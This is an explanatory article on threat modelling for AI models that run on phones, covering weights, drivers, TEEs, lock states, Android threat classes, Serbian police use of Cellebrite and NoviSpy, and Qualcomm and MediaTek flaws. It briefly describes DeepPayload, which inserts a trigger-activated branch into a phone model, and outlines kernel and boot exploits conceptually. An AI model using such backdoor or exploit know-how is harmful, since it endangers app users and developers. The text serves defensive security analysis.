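# Threat modelling for on-device AI: how attacks vary with where and how a device is used

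## What on-device AI puts at risk and how a threat model describes it

On-device AI uses a model that is stored and runs on the user's device rather than on a remote server. Phones use it to repair photos, answer questions about a document and tell apart the speakers in a recording. Computers, cameras and cars use it too. Many of these devices have an AI accelerator, also called a neural processing unit (NPU), which is a chip, or part of a chip, built to run neural networks quickly. Apple's Neural Engine and Qualcomm's Hexagon are examples.

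On-device AI can keep personal data on the device, respond sooner because nothing travels to a server, and work without a connection. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), contrasts these advantages with a new exposure to attack. When a phone uses a cloud service, it sends a request and displays the reply, while the model and all the intermediate calculations stay on the provider's machines. With on-device AI, the model and calculations are on a device that people lose, lend, hand over at borders and sometimes take apart.

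A threat model is a written account of what a product must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and which threats its makers leave out. For on-device AI, it depends heavily on the setting, which is the circumstances in which someone uses the device, including who can touch it and who can install software on it. It also depends on the device's parts, most of which handle a photo as the device processes it.

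### One photo, from camera to result

Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that recognises skin cancer. The user photographs a patch of skin, and the app returns a prediction, such as melanoma, and a referral to a dermatologist.

The app first gets the image through the phone's camera interface. It resizes the picture, normalises the pixel values and arranges them as a tensor, an array of numbers in the shape the model requires. The asset at this stage is the user's photo, an asset being anything that an attacker may want to read, change or disable. The photo needs protection from tampering as well as disclosure, because someone who alters it between the camera and the model can also alter the diagnosis.

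The next thing at risk is the model file, which contains the network's structure, its weights (the numbers learned in training), a description of valid inputs and outputs, and extras such as the list of labels. Developers usually package these in a standard format, such as LiteRT's .tflite or Core ML's .mlmodel, and often shrink the model to fit the phone. The weights belong to the app's developer or to whoever licensed them to the developer. For a large language model, they may have cost millions of dollars to train (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *FlexServe*). A competitor may want to copy the file, and a saboteur may want to change it so that the app misses melanomas.

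A software library called the runtime loads the model file, sets aside memory for the intermediate numbers and sends each operation to the main processor, the graphics chip or the NPU. Some developers encrypt the file, but the runtime needs readable weights, so the decrypted model is in memory during use. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, identify this as the weakness of file encryption. The intermediate numbers derive from both the photo and the weights, so leaking them can hurt both the user and the developer.

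Apps can use an accelerator only through a driver, the privileged software that gives apps and the operating system access to a piece of hardware. *EdgeALM* (2026), a paper on accelerator design, treats the runtime and driver as jointly supporting model execution. Drivers commonly run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can reach all of the normal system's memory and devices. They are also large. Wang and colleagues estimate that the Linux driver for one NPU from the Chinese chip company Rockchip, together with the parts of Linux it relies on, comes to more than 60,000 lines of code. The asset at this stage is control of the device. Chip and device makers write the driver and are responsible for it, but a flaw in it endangers everyone with data on the phone.

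The driver gives the accelerator memory addresses, and the accelerator reads the photo's tensor and the model's weights from main memory and writes its answer back there. This is called direct memory access (DMA), and it saves the main processor a lot of copying. When an app's own code accesses memory, the processor checks that the memory belongs to that app, but an accelerator's reads and writes bypass that check. Danduri and Machiry (2026) note in *Speed Kills* that such chips have little information about which memory belongs to the kernel and which belongs to an app.

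A separate component, the system memory-management unit (SMMU, or IOMMU), can restrict DMA. It uses a table to translate each address that a device requests, and the device cannot reach memory that has no entry in the table. The kernel normally maintains the table, so an attacker who controls the kernel can add entries. Wu and colleagues' design has to withstand a hostile kernel, so it intercepts every attempt to reconfigure the SMMU. If the table gives a device access to more memory than it needs, whatever else is in that memory is at risk, which may include other apps' data, encryption keys and the kernel itself.

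Finally the app turns the model's output into words. This result may be more sensitive than the picture, since a stranger can understand "melanoma" without medical training. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains that, by default, users control data in shared storage, apps control data in their private directories, and the platform controls certain system locations. The user therefore controls a photo in the shared gallery, while the app controls a diagnosis in its private folder, even though both concern the user's skin. The paper treats control as a technical matter, separate from legal ownership. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for AI agents on small devices, also allows for the runtime, the model and the surrounding apps to come from different companies. A threat model that lists "the AI feature" as one asset doesn't show which parties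 control the data or supply the components.

### Secure hardware and secure boot

Modern phones have two mechanisms that are meant to keep working even when other software fails. One is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory the normal operating system cannot read. Arm's version, TrustZone, divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a minimal operating system and a few trusted programs. According to Wang and colleagues, a hardware controller marks up to eight continuous regions of memory as secure, blocks the normal world from them, and prevents any device outside the secure world from reaching them through direct memory access (DMA).

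Manufacturers have mostly used the secure world for small jobs such as guarding keys, and it is poorly suited to AI models. Wu and colleagues calculate that a language model with eight billion weights needs about 7.5 gigabytes even when compressed, and a phone cannot easily set aside that much memory in one block. Switching the NPU between the two worlds is also awkward, because its driver tracks the chip's state and that record does not carry over. Existing phones therefore leave the NPU in the normal world, so the skin photo, the weights and the result all pass through ordinary memory even on a phone with a TEE.

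Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next. According to LineageOS's *Qualcomm's Chain of Trust*, the first code on Qualcomm chips is in storage that nobody can rewrite, and permanent fuses record which keys the chip accepts. That code checks and starts a second loader, which brings up more of the hardware. Android's own version, described in the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot*, extends the chain to the system partitions and adds rollback protection, which prevents an attacker from installing an older and more vulnerable release. At each check the phone computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, and compares it with a signed value. If the two differ, Android does not load, according to Android Open Source Project documentation.

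Secure boot has two limits that matter for the threat model. The first is that no update can fix flaws in its initial stage, because that stage is unwritable. *A deep dive into Cellebrite Android support as of February 2025* (2025), an analysis of phone-unlocking tools by the Italian group Osservatorio Nessuno, reports such flaws in some MediaTek processors, where they expose the entire chain, including the TEE. The second is that secure boot checks code only as it loads. Wu and colleagues assume that the kernel is uncompromised at start-up and that an attacker takes it over afterwards, which is a fair description of most software attacks.

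### Off, locked after use, unlocked

Phones encrypt their storage, so what a person can read from one depends on when they pick it up.

A phone that is off, or has not been unlocked since it restarted, is in the state forensic examiners call before first unlock. The Android Open Source Project's *File-based encryption* describes two kinds of storage. Device-encrypted storage opens at start-up so that alarms can ring and calls can come in. Credential-encrypted storage, where apps keep their data by default, opens only after the user enters a PIN, pattern or password. A six-digit PIN has only a million possibilities, so its protection depends mainly on hardware that limits the rate of guessing. This is either a separate security chip called a secure element or, on phones that lack one, the TEE. Osservatorio Nessuno warns that an attacker who breaks the TEE may be able to guess on another machine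 without that limit, which would make a numerical PIN of fewer than ten digits useless.

Once the user has entered the PIN and locked the screen again, the phone is in the state called after first unlock. It looks the same from outside, but keys remain in memory so that apps can keep working in the background. On an iPhone, the developer's choice of protection class determines how long a key stays there, according to Apple's *Data Protection classes*. In the strictest class, the phone discards the key shortly after locking, within about ten seconds if the owner requires the passcode immediately. The default class for third-party apps keeps the key in memory until the phone restarts. If the skin app's developer didn't change the setting, the photos have this weaker protection. Keys left in memory matter to someone holding the phone because memory chips retain their contents briefly after the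 power goes. *One key to rule them all* (2021), a forensic paper on recovering Android's master key from memory, explains that cooling the chips extends this from under a second to several minutes.

The state can also change while nobody is using the phone. 9to5Google reported that in April 2025 Google added a feature that restarts an Android phone after it has been locked for three consecutive days, which returns it to the state before first unlock.

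Anyone holding an unlocked phone can open any app that doesn't require a separate password. Storage encryption doesn't stop them, because the phone decrypts data for whoever is using it.

### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model has five parts: the assets, the adversaries, each adversary's abilities, the trust boundaries and the exclusions. Trust boundaries separate the components that the designers rely on from those that they assume may turn hostile. Exclusions are the attacks that the designers do not try to stop.

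Wang and colleagues wrote a threat model for TZ-LLM, a system that runs a language model inside TrustZone. The assets are the model's weights and intermediate results that could help someone reconstruct them. The adversary is a curious user or a malicious app that has taken over the normal operating system. This adversary can read memory and storage, direct other hardware to make hostile DMA requests, and feed false information to the secure side. The trusted components are the processor and NPU hardware, the small secure operating system, a cut-down NPU driver and the software that runs the model. Everything in the normal world is untrusted, as are other programs in the TEE. The threat model excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. It also excludes attacks on the cryptography, denial of service (making the model unavailable), and side channels, which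 are leaks through physical or timing effects such as power use.

That list of assets leaves out the user's photo because its purpose is to protect a company's model from the phone's user. Wu and colleagues do include the user's data. They designed FlexServe to protect the weights, input and output from an attacker who controls the kernel. But they make an exception for requests from apps in the normal world, whose input and output the attacker can still read or change. An ordinary photo app runs in the normal world, so for the skin app, the design would protect the developer's weights but leave the patient's picture exposed while the app handles it.

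Both designs are reasonable, and both papers are open about the limits. But a vendor who reads only that a design "protects on-device AI" can miss those limits. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies vary considerably in their threat models and in the access they assume an attacker has. Two systems described as secure may therefore protect different assets from different people.

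### Android's classes of threat

Mayrhofer and other engineers at Google published Android's threat model in 2019 and revised it in December 2020 for Android 11. They start from the facts that people lose mobile devices or have them stolen, and that the devices routinely connect to untrusted networks. They sort the threats into four groups and number them within each group, where a higher number generally means a more capable adversary.

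The physical group has four classes.

In T.P1, the adversary is near the device but does not hold it, and may control every radio link to it, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the mobile network.

T.P2 covers an adversary who has complete physical control of a device that is switched off, for example at border control or a customs check. The adversary may have the resources of a state.

T.P3: the adversary has complete physical control of a device with a locked screen, like a thief who wants data for identity theft.

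T.P4 covers cases where a different but authorised person is using an unlocked device. Examples include abuse by an intimate partner and a traveller handing over an unlocked phone at a border.

Border checks appear under both T.P2 and T.P4. The officer may be the same person in both cases, but the state of the phone and whether its owner cooperated differ. T.P3 is too coarse for on-device AI. It covers any locked screen, whether or not the user has entered the PIN since the last restart, and a phone holds very different data in memory before and after that entry. A vendor who adopts the Android classes should split T.P3 along this line.

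The network group contains eavesdropping (T.N1) and active interference with traffic (T.N2). On-device AI avoids exposing the photo to these threats, but a model that the app downloads after installation still crosses the network.

The app group is the longest, with seven classes, because Android by design lets users install software from any source. A hostile app may misuse functions offered by Android (T.A1), as spyware does, or by other apps (T.A2). Code on a web page may run without the user's explicit consent (T.A3). An app may imitate another's screen to collect a password (T.A4), read what another app displays (T.A5) or inject taps and keystrokes into it (T.A6). It may also exploit bugs in the operating system, such as those in drivers (T.A7), and this class covers the NPU's driver. Such attacks have become cheaper. *Aftershock* (2026), from the University of California, Riverside,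 reports that AI agents turned public Linux fixes into 17 working takeovers of Android from an untrusted app, at a median cost of $321.

The content group covers data that arrives from outside. T.D1 is the abuse of identifiers such as phone numbers. T.D2 is the exploitation of code that processes untrusted content, for instance a media library that opens a picture. If the user of the skin app loads an image that someone else sent, the image can be crafted to exploit the software that decodes it, before any model processes it.

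That makes fifteen classes, and the phone's owner is the adversary in none of them. Android allows an action only if the user, the developer and the platform all consent. Its security model treats the files inside an app package as public and covers only devices that meet Android's specification. A phone does not meet the specification if its owner has rooted it, which means modifying it so that programs can run outside Android's restrictions. The security model therefore does not cover an owner who wants to copy the developer's AI model.

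### Three adversaries of the model

Huang and colleagues sort adversaries differently, by the point at which they touch the AI system.

An input-level adversary controls the data the model receives but does not tamper with the model or the phone. The adversary tries to make the model give a wrong answer, or a specific answer the adversary has chosen, for an image that looks normal to a person.

A model-level adversary has the model file and can copy its weights and structure for use elsewhere, or change them. The survey describes DeepPayload, an attack that takes a phone model apart, adds a branch that reacts to a particular visual trigger, and reassembles the model. The altered model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

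An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the model while it runs. During that time, memory holds the decrypted weights and the user's data, and the phone's power consumption can reveal something about the network's structure. The paper rates the model-level adversary as more practical than the input-level one, because every installation of the app gives someone a copy of the model file.

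This scheme includes a case that Android's misses, in which an attacker holds the model file lawfully. But it barely covers how an attacker gets near the phone. A stranger or a spouse can read a diagnosis by opening the app, without touching the input, the file or the execution. A vendor needs the Android classes to describe how an adversary reaches the device, and the survey's three to describe what they can then do to the model.

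### One phone, four adversaries

Suppose that the phone with the skin app belongs to a woman who used it this morning and has since locked it.

A thief takes the phone from a café table. He has the hardware but not the PIN, which puts him in class T.P3, and the phone is in the after-first-unlock state. He wants money, which he could get from the phone itself or from the accounts and identity documents on it. He has no use for the skin model, and he could get it by installing the app on his own phone. His chances depend on the keys in memory, the hardware that limits PIN guesses, and whether he starts his attack before the phone restarts.

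Her partner knows the PIN. He starts in T.P4, with an unlocked phone and a few minutes alone with it. He wants the diagnosis or the pictures, and he needs no technical skill to get them. Secure boot, the TEE and the storage encryption can all work as designed without slowing him down, so any protection has to come from the app, either by requiring a separate password or by not keeping a history.

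Attackers who use a malicious app, such as a game, don't need physical access to the phone. The owner installs the app herself, and it starts inside the system with the limited rights of any app. The attackers may want other apps' data or control of the whole device, and they may be attacking thousands of phones at once. They look for a bug in the kernel or a driver (T.A7), or in the accelerator, which has direct access to memory. If they succeed, they also become execution-level adversaries, able to read the photo and the weights while these are in use.

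The owner has the strongest starting position of the four. She has the phone, the PIN and as much time as she likes, and she can root the device or run the app under analysis tools. The photos are already hers, so the only thing on the phone that she lacks is the developer's model, which makes her a model-level adversary as soon as she installs the app. The lock screen cannot keep her out, and encrypting the model file only delays her until the runtime decrypts it. To stop her, the developer would have to run the model in a part of the phone she cannot read. In practice that means the TEE, and the NPU is outside it.

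## Confiscation: seized phones in Serbia

Police who take a phone can keep it for hours, connect it to commercial unlocking equipment and sometimes order its owner to enter the PIN. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) documents how Serbia's police and Security Information Agency (BIA) did this to journalists and activists. Most of the cases date from 2024, a year of large anti-government protests. Officers took the phones during traffic stops, arrests and interviews, and usually returned them within hours.

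They used two products. UFED, a set of tools that the Israeli company Cellebrite sells to police forces and other agencies, unlocks phones and copies their contents. NoviSpy is previously unknown Android spyware that keeps working after the owner gets the phone back. Some of the phones show traces of both products and some of only one.

| Owner and date | Phone | How officers got past the lock | What they did next |
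|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan Bjelić, environmental activist, 17 December 2023 | Xiaomi Mi 10T Pro, Qualcomm chip | He gave his PIN under a written order | Copied the data with Cellebrite; no trace of NoviSpy |
| Slaviša Milanov, journalist, 21 February 2024 | Xiaomi Redmi Note 10S, MediaTek chip | Cellebrite, on a phone that was off | Installed NoviSpy, then probably copied the data |
| Ivan Milosavljević Buki, environmental activist, 22 August 2024 | Android phone, model not named | An officer walked off with it unlocked | Tried to install apps, which Android blocked |
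| An activist from the organisation Krokodil, 1 October 2024 | Samsung Galaxy S24+ | They apparently knew the unlock pattern | Installed NoviSpy and exported the contacts |
| Nikola Ristić, youth activist, 3 November 2024 | Honor 20 Pro, Kirin chip | Cellebrite, on a phone locked after use | Installed NoviSpy; no sign of copying |

The evidence comes from logs and leftover files on the phones. Etienne Maynier of Human Rights Watch reviewed a draft of the findings and judged the methods sound, though he did not have the original data.

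### Getting past the lock

Traffic police stopped Milanov and took him to a station for alcohol and drug tests, which were negative. He switched his phone off and left it at reception, and nobody asked him for the passcode. While men in plain clothes questioned him about his journalism, someone connected the phone to Cellebrite equipment. The logs show an unusual start-up at 11:28. Four minutes later, a program was running with root privileges, which give full control of the system. By 11:53 the officers seem to have had his passcode, and by 12:40 NoviSpy was sending data to its server.

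Milanov's phone was in the before-first-unlock state, which should be the hardest to attack. Amnesty International could not identify the flaw that Cellebrite used. Leaked Cellebrite documents list PIN guessing as a supported feature on switched-off MediaTek phones from several makers, including Xiaomi. This feature is consistent with the unfixable start-up flaws that Osservatorio Nessuno reported in some MediaTek processors, but no log from Milanov's phone confirms that Cellebrite used one of them.

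Ristić's phone had been on since the previous day, so it was in the after-first-unlock state, with encryption keys in memory. It had also received no security updates since August 2020, so Cellebrite may have needed only a flaw that was already public. About an hour after Cellebrite's software broke into the phone, officers installed NoviSpy. The spyware was still running a week later, and its operators had changed its upload interval from 30 seconds to three minutes.

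The other two phones that BIA held needed no unlocking tool. The Krokodil activist had come to BIA to discuss an intrusion at the organisation's office. Officers asked the activist to restart the phone, supposedly to make sure it wasn't recording, and the activist drew the unlock pattern in a room with several cameras. The phone then stayed in a jacket outside the interview room. Someone turned it on at 10:20 and had installed both parts of NoviSpy by 10:27.

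Buki had locked his phone in a locker and had the key. An officer asked him to fetch it and play a video of an assault he had reported, kept scrolling so that the screen would not lock, and then left the room with it to take a call. An attempt to install an app on the phone failed because Google Play Protect, Android's scanner for harmful apps, required a fingerprint or PIN before it would allow an untrusted app. Users could previously dismiss its warning with a tap. The failed installation left no copy of the app to examine, so Amnesty inferred that it was NoviSpy from BIA's presence and the similarity to the other cases.

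### What NoviSpy collects

NoviSpy consists of two apps. One uses Android's device administrator permissions to collect call records, contacts and text messages, and it can record through the microphone. The other takes screenshots by misusing Android's accessibility features, which exist to help people with disabilities use a phone. It also copies saved files, tracks the phone's location and operates the camera.

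The spyware cannot download everything that other apps store, but its screenshots partly make up for this. Amnesty's analysts recovered screenshots of Signal and WhatsApp messages that NoviSpy had taken while the Krokodil activist was reading them. Those apps encrypt messages as they travel between phones, but this doesn't stop spyware on the phone from capturing the screen. It could capture a diagnosis from the skin app just as easily, even if the photo and the model had never left the phone.

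Amnesty International attributes NoviSpy to BIA with high confidence. The copy on the Krokodil activist's phone sent data to an internet address in a range that BIA uses, and its settings contained a phone number linked to a BIA employee. The total number of victims is hard to establish. Each copy carries a user number, which was 621 on the activist's phone and 644 on Ristić's a month later, so the operators probably created more than 20 copies in that time, though they may not have installed them all. Google used Amnesty's evidence to find other infected phones, removed the spyware and warned the people it had identified as targets. BIA did not reply to Amnesty's questions.

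### The signal-processor driver

Police took Bjelić off a bus on the day of a disputed election and gave him a written order to unlock his phone. The officers had his PIN, which let them turn on the connection that programmers use to control a phone over USB. That connection cannot read the private data of apps such as Signal, so Cellebrite's software attacked the kernel to turn limited access into control of the system, which is called privilege escalation. It did this through adsprpc, Qualcomm's driver for a coprocessor called the digital signal processor (DSP).

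Jenkins, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, described the driver in December 2024. Programs mainly use it to pass multimedia work to the DSP, which does it more efficiently than the main processor. A program calls a function in the usual way, and the function runs on the DSP. The driver gives the DSP direct access (DMA) to the memory that holds each picture or sound, which avoids copying it across.

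The driver keeps a record of each region of shared memory and counts how many jobs still need it. When none do, the driver frees the record and the kernel can reuse the record's memory. A use-after-free error occurs when part of the system keeps using the address of a freed record. If an attacker has since filled that memory, the driver treats the attacker's data as its own record.

CVE-2024-43047 was a flaw in how the driver closed a job. The DSP returned a list of identifiers for the regions it had finished with. The driver looked up the record for each identifier and lowered its count, without checking that it was the record whose count it had raised at the start. It could therefore free a record that another job was still using. Another researcher, Conghui Wang, found a second route to the same error, in which an attacker loads their own unsigned code onto the DSP and has it return false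 identifiers. This was possible because the driver was designed as if the DSP's replies could be trusted.

### From crash logs to six flaws

Project Zero had six crash logs but not Cellebrite's exploit. Amnesty had recovered the logs, and Google's Threat Analysis Group had passed them on. Four contained useful information, with references to adsprpc and a process called falcon. Amnesty had found a program of that name on Bjelić's phone and an identical copy on Milanov's, and attributes it to Cellebrite.

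The driver identifies its communication channels with small numbers, from 0 to about 6, but the logs gave one channel as 1702834303. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty noticed that this was a date, stored as computers often do in seconds since the start of 1970. The date was 17 December 2023, the day the officers had Bjelić's phone. Jenkins later worked out that the number was probably the time a file was last changed. The exploit had apparently filled a freed record with data about that file, and the driver then read the time as the channel number.

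The logs did not show which error had freed the record, so Jenkins gave up trying to identify it directly and started reviewing the driver's code. A colleague, Jann Horn, quickly found one flaw and Jenkins found five more, all within about two and a half months. Some were more useful to an attacker than others. One takes at least 14 hours to trigger, and another reveals where the kernel keeps certain data but does not corrupt anything.

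The crashes suggested that a shared-memory record had been freed too early, which three of the six flaws could cause. Exploiting CVE-2024-33060 would have left messages in the logs, but they were missing. CVE-2024-49848 affects only kernels newer than the one on Bjelić's phone, which left CVE-2024-43047. Jenkins acknowledges that this is not proof, but Google's two teams considered the match close enough to classify the flaw as exploited.

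### How long the fixes took

Google reported CVE-2024-43047 to Qualcomm in August 2024. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-43047 (GCVE-0-2024-43047)* (2024) shows that the public record of the flaw dates from 7 October, almost ten months after the attack on Bjelić's phone. Qualcomm does not send updates to phone owners itself. According to The Hacker News (2024), it gave patches to device makers and strongly recommended that they install them as soon as possible. That last step can be slow. In December 2023, Bjelić's phone was still running the security patches of March 2023. Newer patches would not have stopped this attack, because the flaw was a zero-day, exploited before Qualcomm had a fix.

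Qualcomm missed the industry's usual 90-day deadline for two of the six flaws. One of them, CVE-2024-49848, was a serious flaw in a driver that attackers were already using. It was still unfixed when Jenkins published his findings, 145 days after Google reported it to Qualcomm. It appears in Qualcomm's *April 2025 bulletin* (2025), more than eight months after the report.

Qualcomm replaced the driver with a second version from May 2025. In *From Zero To Root*, a talk at the 2026 OffensiveCon security conference, Gong presented seven flaws in the old version and four in the new one. Project Zero may already have found some of the seven. One of the flaws in the new version, CVE-2025-47394, lets an app with no permissions take full control of the latest Qualcomm devices, despite the kernel's defences against such attacks. Cellebrite's operators had physical access to Bjelić's phone and knew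 his PIN, but Gong's attack needs only an app that the owner has installed. The driver therefore belongs in a vendor's threat model under malicious apps (T.A7) as well as under physical access.

### What this has to do with AI

Jenkins describes multimedia work and does not mention neural networks, but the two are connected through the hardware. Hexagon, Qualcomm's AI accelerator, developed out of its signal processors, and Qualcomm's software for running neural networks on Hexagon uses the same remote-call system, FastRPC. However, a Qualcomm chip can contain several signal processors, and some handle only audio or the mobile connection. There is no evidence that a neural network was running on Bjelić's phone during the attack.

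The attackers wanted the phones' contents, not an AI model. They copied Bjelić's data, exported the Krokodil activist's contacts and looked through the photo gallery. The driver interested Cellebrite because it runs inside the kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can read any app's private folder on an unlocked phone, including the skin app's photos and diagnoses. The phone's owner would have been exposed to this attack even if they had never used an AI feature, because the driver was on the phone either way.

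### A student's phone, opened over USB

Nine days after the December report came out, plain-clothes officers in Belgrade forced a 23-year-old student into a car outside a ruling-party event. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist*, published in February 2025, calls him Vedran to protect his identity. At the police station he switched off his Samsung Galaxy A32 and handed it over, and officers questioned him for six hours.

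This attack targeted the drivers for USB accessories. A newly connected accessory sends an identification number, which the Linux kernel, on which Android is built, uses to choose a driver. Cellebrite's adapter can imitate accessories, so it can control which driver runs. On Vedran's phone it imitated, in turn, a webcam, two sound cards, a touch pad and a mouse. Most of these products need special handling that programmers had added to Linux more than a decade earlier. The imitations that left a version number all gave the same one, 12.34. The equipment connected the imitation mouse at least 42 times and had full control of the phone about four minutes after the first connection.

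Researchers at Google linked three flaws to this set of exploits. The webcam driver could write outside the memory set aside for it (CVE-2024-53104), and the sound-card driver had a similar weakness (CVE-2024-53197). The touch-pad driver leaked leftover kernel memory (CVE-2024-50302), which can help an attacker exploit the other two. Linux developers had fixed all three by February 2025, but Android's security bulletins had included only the webcam fix. According to Amnesty International, that fix alone was enough to stop the exploits from taking control of a phone. The flaws were in code that all Android phones share, whatever their chip, so they could have affected more than a billion devices.

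Officers then tried to install an app, but the attempt apparently failed at a prompt for a fingerprint or PIN, as one had on Buki's phone. The logs do not show which app it was.

In October 2024, while Amnesty was researching its report, Cellebrite wrote that it licenses its products only for lawful use, with a warrant or consent. It responded to the December findings by saying that its products do not install malware and that it would investigate. Amnesty's evidence is compatible with the statement about malware. Amnesty found no Cellebrite feature for installing spyware, and officers could have added NoviSpy by hand once a phone was unlocked. But Milanov and Ristić had not given up their codes, so the officers could not have unlocked their phones without a tool like Cellebrite's. On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" in Serbia from using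 its products. It did not tell Amnesty how long this would last or what those customers would have to do to regain access.

### When the owner has to unlock the phone

In many of the searches in Serbia, police made people hand over their phones and either give their PINs or unlock the phones themselves, so no trick or exploit was needed at the lock screen. They did this to activists who were called in for interviews, but were not suspects, after the protests of July and August 2024 against a lithium mine. Amnesty International accepts that this procedure and the order to Bjelić followed Serbian law, but disputes that searching peaceful protesters' phones in this way was legitimate.

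A border officer who persuades or compels a traveller to unlock a phone is in the same technical position, though the officer's legal powers differ from country to country. Android's threat model classes this as T.P4. Encryption and limits on PIN guessing no longer help once the phone is unlocked.

A vendor can still limit what officers do with a seized phone, for example by asking for the PIN or fingerprint again before a sensitive action, such as installing an untrusted app, turning on developer access or switching off Play Protect. This check stopped the officer who had Buki's unlocked phone but not his PIN, though it would not have stopped the officers who apparently knew the Krokodil activist's pattern. A fingerprint also offers little protection if officers can make the owner touch the sensor.

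An officer with the PIN can scroll through messages and photograph the screen, but needs a privilege escalation exploit, such as one for a kernel flaw, to copy every app's private data. If Qualcomm had found CVE-2024-43047 first, the officers could still have read whatever Bjelić's phone displayed, but they would have needed another flaw to copy all of his data for later analysis. Amnesty International argues that vendors have put much more effort into stopping remote attacks than into stopping people who hold the device, and asks them to include forensic tools in their threat models. It recommends that locked phones refuse new USB accessories, which would have blocked the imitation devices connected to Vedran's phone. It also suggests automatic restarts. These can return a phone to the safer state before first unlock, but a delay of several days is too long when officers need only an hour.

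Warnings help owners discover tampering after it has happened. The Krokodil activist saw a notification about the exported contacts less than an hour after leaving the interview, which led to NoviSpy being found on the phone. Android could also alert owners when an app gains access to the screen or when someone turns off security updates, as the same officers did. The alert would have to remain visible until the owner gets the phone back, even if an officer tries to dismiss it.

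Seizure can also expose data that is not on the phone. Cellebrite sells a product that takes saved passwords and login tokens from a phone and uses them to download data from the owner's online accounts. Vendors can prevent stolen tokens from working on another machine by tying them to the phone's secure hardware.

None of this stops someone holding the unlocked phone from reading the screen. The skin app could require a separate password, as it could to keep out the partner who knows the PIN, but officers can demand that password too. It is safer for the app to delete photos and diagnoses once the user has seen the result.

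## Theft: a flaw that opens switched-off phones

A thief cannot order the owner to enter a PIN, and few thieves have police unlocking tools, so what they can get from a locked phone depends on how easily they can break in. In March 2026 the Donjon, a research team at the French company Ledger, disclosed a flaw in phones with MediaTek chips that made breaking in very easy. Android Authority reported that the team connected a CMF Phone 1, made by the company Nothing, to a laptop and broke its basic security in 45 seconds, without starting Android. They recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the seed phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets. A seed phrase is a list of words that can recreate a wallet's keys, so anyone who has it can spend the money.

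Ledger sells devices that keep such keys off the phone, so it benefits when people distrust phones. But MediaTek has acknowledged the flaw and issued a fix.

### From a USB cable to the PIN

Android phones encrypt their storage with keys specific to the device, so a copy of the storage should be useless anywhere else. Recon's *Forgotten TEE keys in plain sight* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk about the flaw, describes how this works on a MediaTek phone that relies on a TEE. The TEE uses a single secret, the cryptographic root, to derive the keys that decrypt the storage, those that protect the PIN, and those in the Android Keystore, where apps keep their own keys. Anyone who has the root can derive the same keys on another computer.

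The researchers got the root without breaking into the TEE. MediaTek's chips first run the boot ROM, code permanently in the silicon, which checks and starts a second program called the preloader. MediaTek also has a protocol for installing software over USB before Android starts. The researchers could use this protocol to request all the data they needed to calculate the root, without any authentication. They describe the flaw as a decade old.

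An attacker also needs a copy of the encrypted storage. On some models, an add-on to MediaTek's installation software can read it over USB. On others, the attacker has to open the phone and read the memory chip with special equipment, which takes longer. People regarded the add-on as harmless because it copies only encrypted data. The other half of the attack, a data leak, also looks harmless because MediaTek describes the leaked data as "device unique identifiers", and these are of little use without the storage. A threat model that assessed the add-on and the leak separately could easily have accepted both.

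With the root and the storage, the researchers only had to guess the PIN, and they could do that on a laptop, where the TEE's limit on guesses did not apply. Secure boot did not stop them because the flaw was in MediaTek's genuine preloader. The lock screen, Android's permissions and any password the skin app asks for take effect only once Android is running. A long password instead of a PIN should still protect most app data, because the storage keys depend on the password as well as the root.

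The thief who took the woman's phone from the café table had to worry about which keys were in memory and whether the phone would restart. But if the phone has this flaw, he can switch it off himself. That moves him from Android's class T.P3 (locked screen) to T.P2 (switched off), which is normally harder for an attacker.

### Which phones have the flaw

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-20435 in MediaTek's *Product Security Bulletin* (2026), published on 2 March. TechRadar's *'Smartphones were never designed to be vaults'* incorrectly gives the number as CVE-2025-20435. MediaTek lists 35 affected chips and warns that the list may be incomplete. One is the MT6878, sold as the Dimensity 7300 and used in the CMF Phone 1. Oppo, Realme, Vivo and Xiaomi also make phones with chips on the list, according to PhoneArena's *One-in-four Android devices has a flawed chip that can steal your PIN*.

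The researchers estimated that the flaw could affect 25% of Android phones, according to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds*. PhoneArena calculates that share as 875 million phones, while TechRadar's headline puts the number at over a billion.

The estimate covers phones that combine a MediaTek chip with TEE software from Trustonic, and it may be too low. In Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*, Trustonic points out that the same version of its software does not have the problem on other companies' chips, and that some MediaTek chips use different TEE software. Trustonic has an interest in blaming the chip, but MediaTek's account supports this explanation. MediaTek places the error in the preloader, and its fix required no change to Trustonic's software.

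MediaTek rated the flaw as medium. Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) gives it 4.6 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale, mainly because an attacker must have the device. The same flaw would score 7.5 if it could be exploited over a network. A phone vendor concerned about theft should ignore this reduction, since a thief already has the phone.

MediaTek's medium rating may also have made it harder for owners to find out whether their phones are safe. MediaTek sent the fix to phone makers on 5 January 2026. It published the flaw eight weeks later, on 2 March, and said it knew of no attacks using it. As with Qualcomm's patches, each maker then has to release the fix for its own models, and some older phones no longer get updates. PhoneArena advises owners to install Android's March 2026 update, but that month's *Android Security Bulletin* (Android Open Source Project, 2026) lists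 20 other MediaTek flaws and not this one. The medium rating may explain the omission, since all 20 are rated high. A maker must fix the listed flaws before a phone can display the March patch level, but it doesn't have to fix any others. A phone can therefore show "March 2026" in its settings and still be opened by anyone with a laptop. To find out whether a phone has the fix, its owner has to ask the maker about this flaw by number.

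### Flaws that no update can repair

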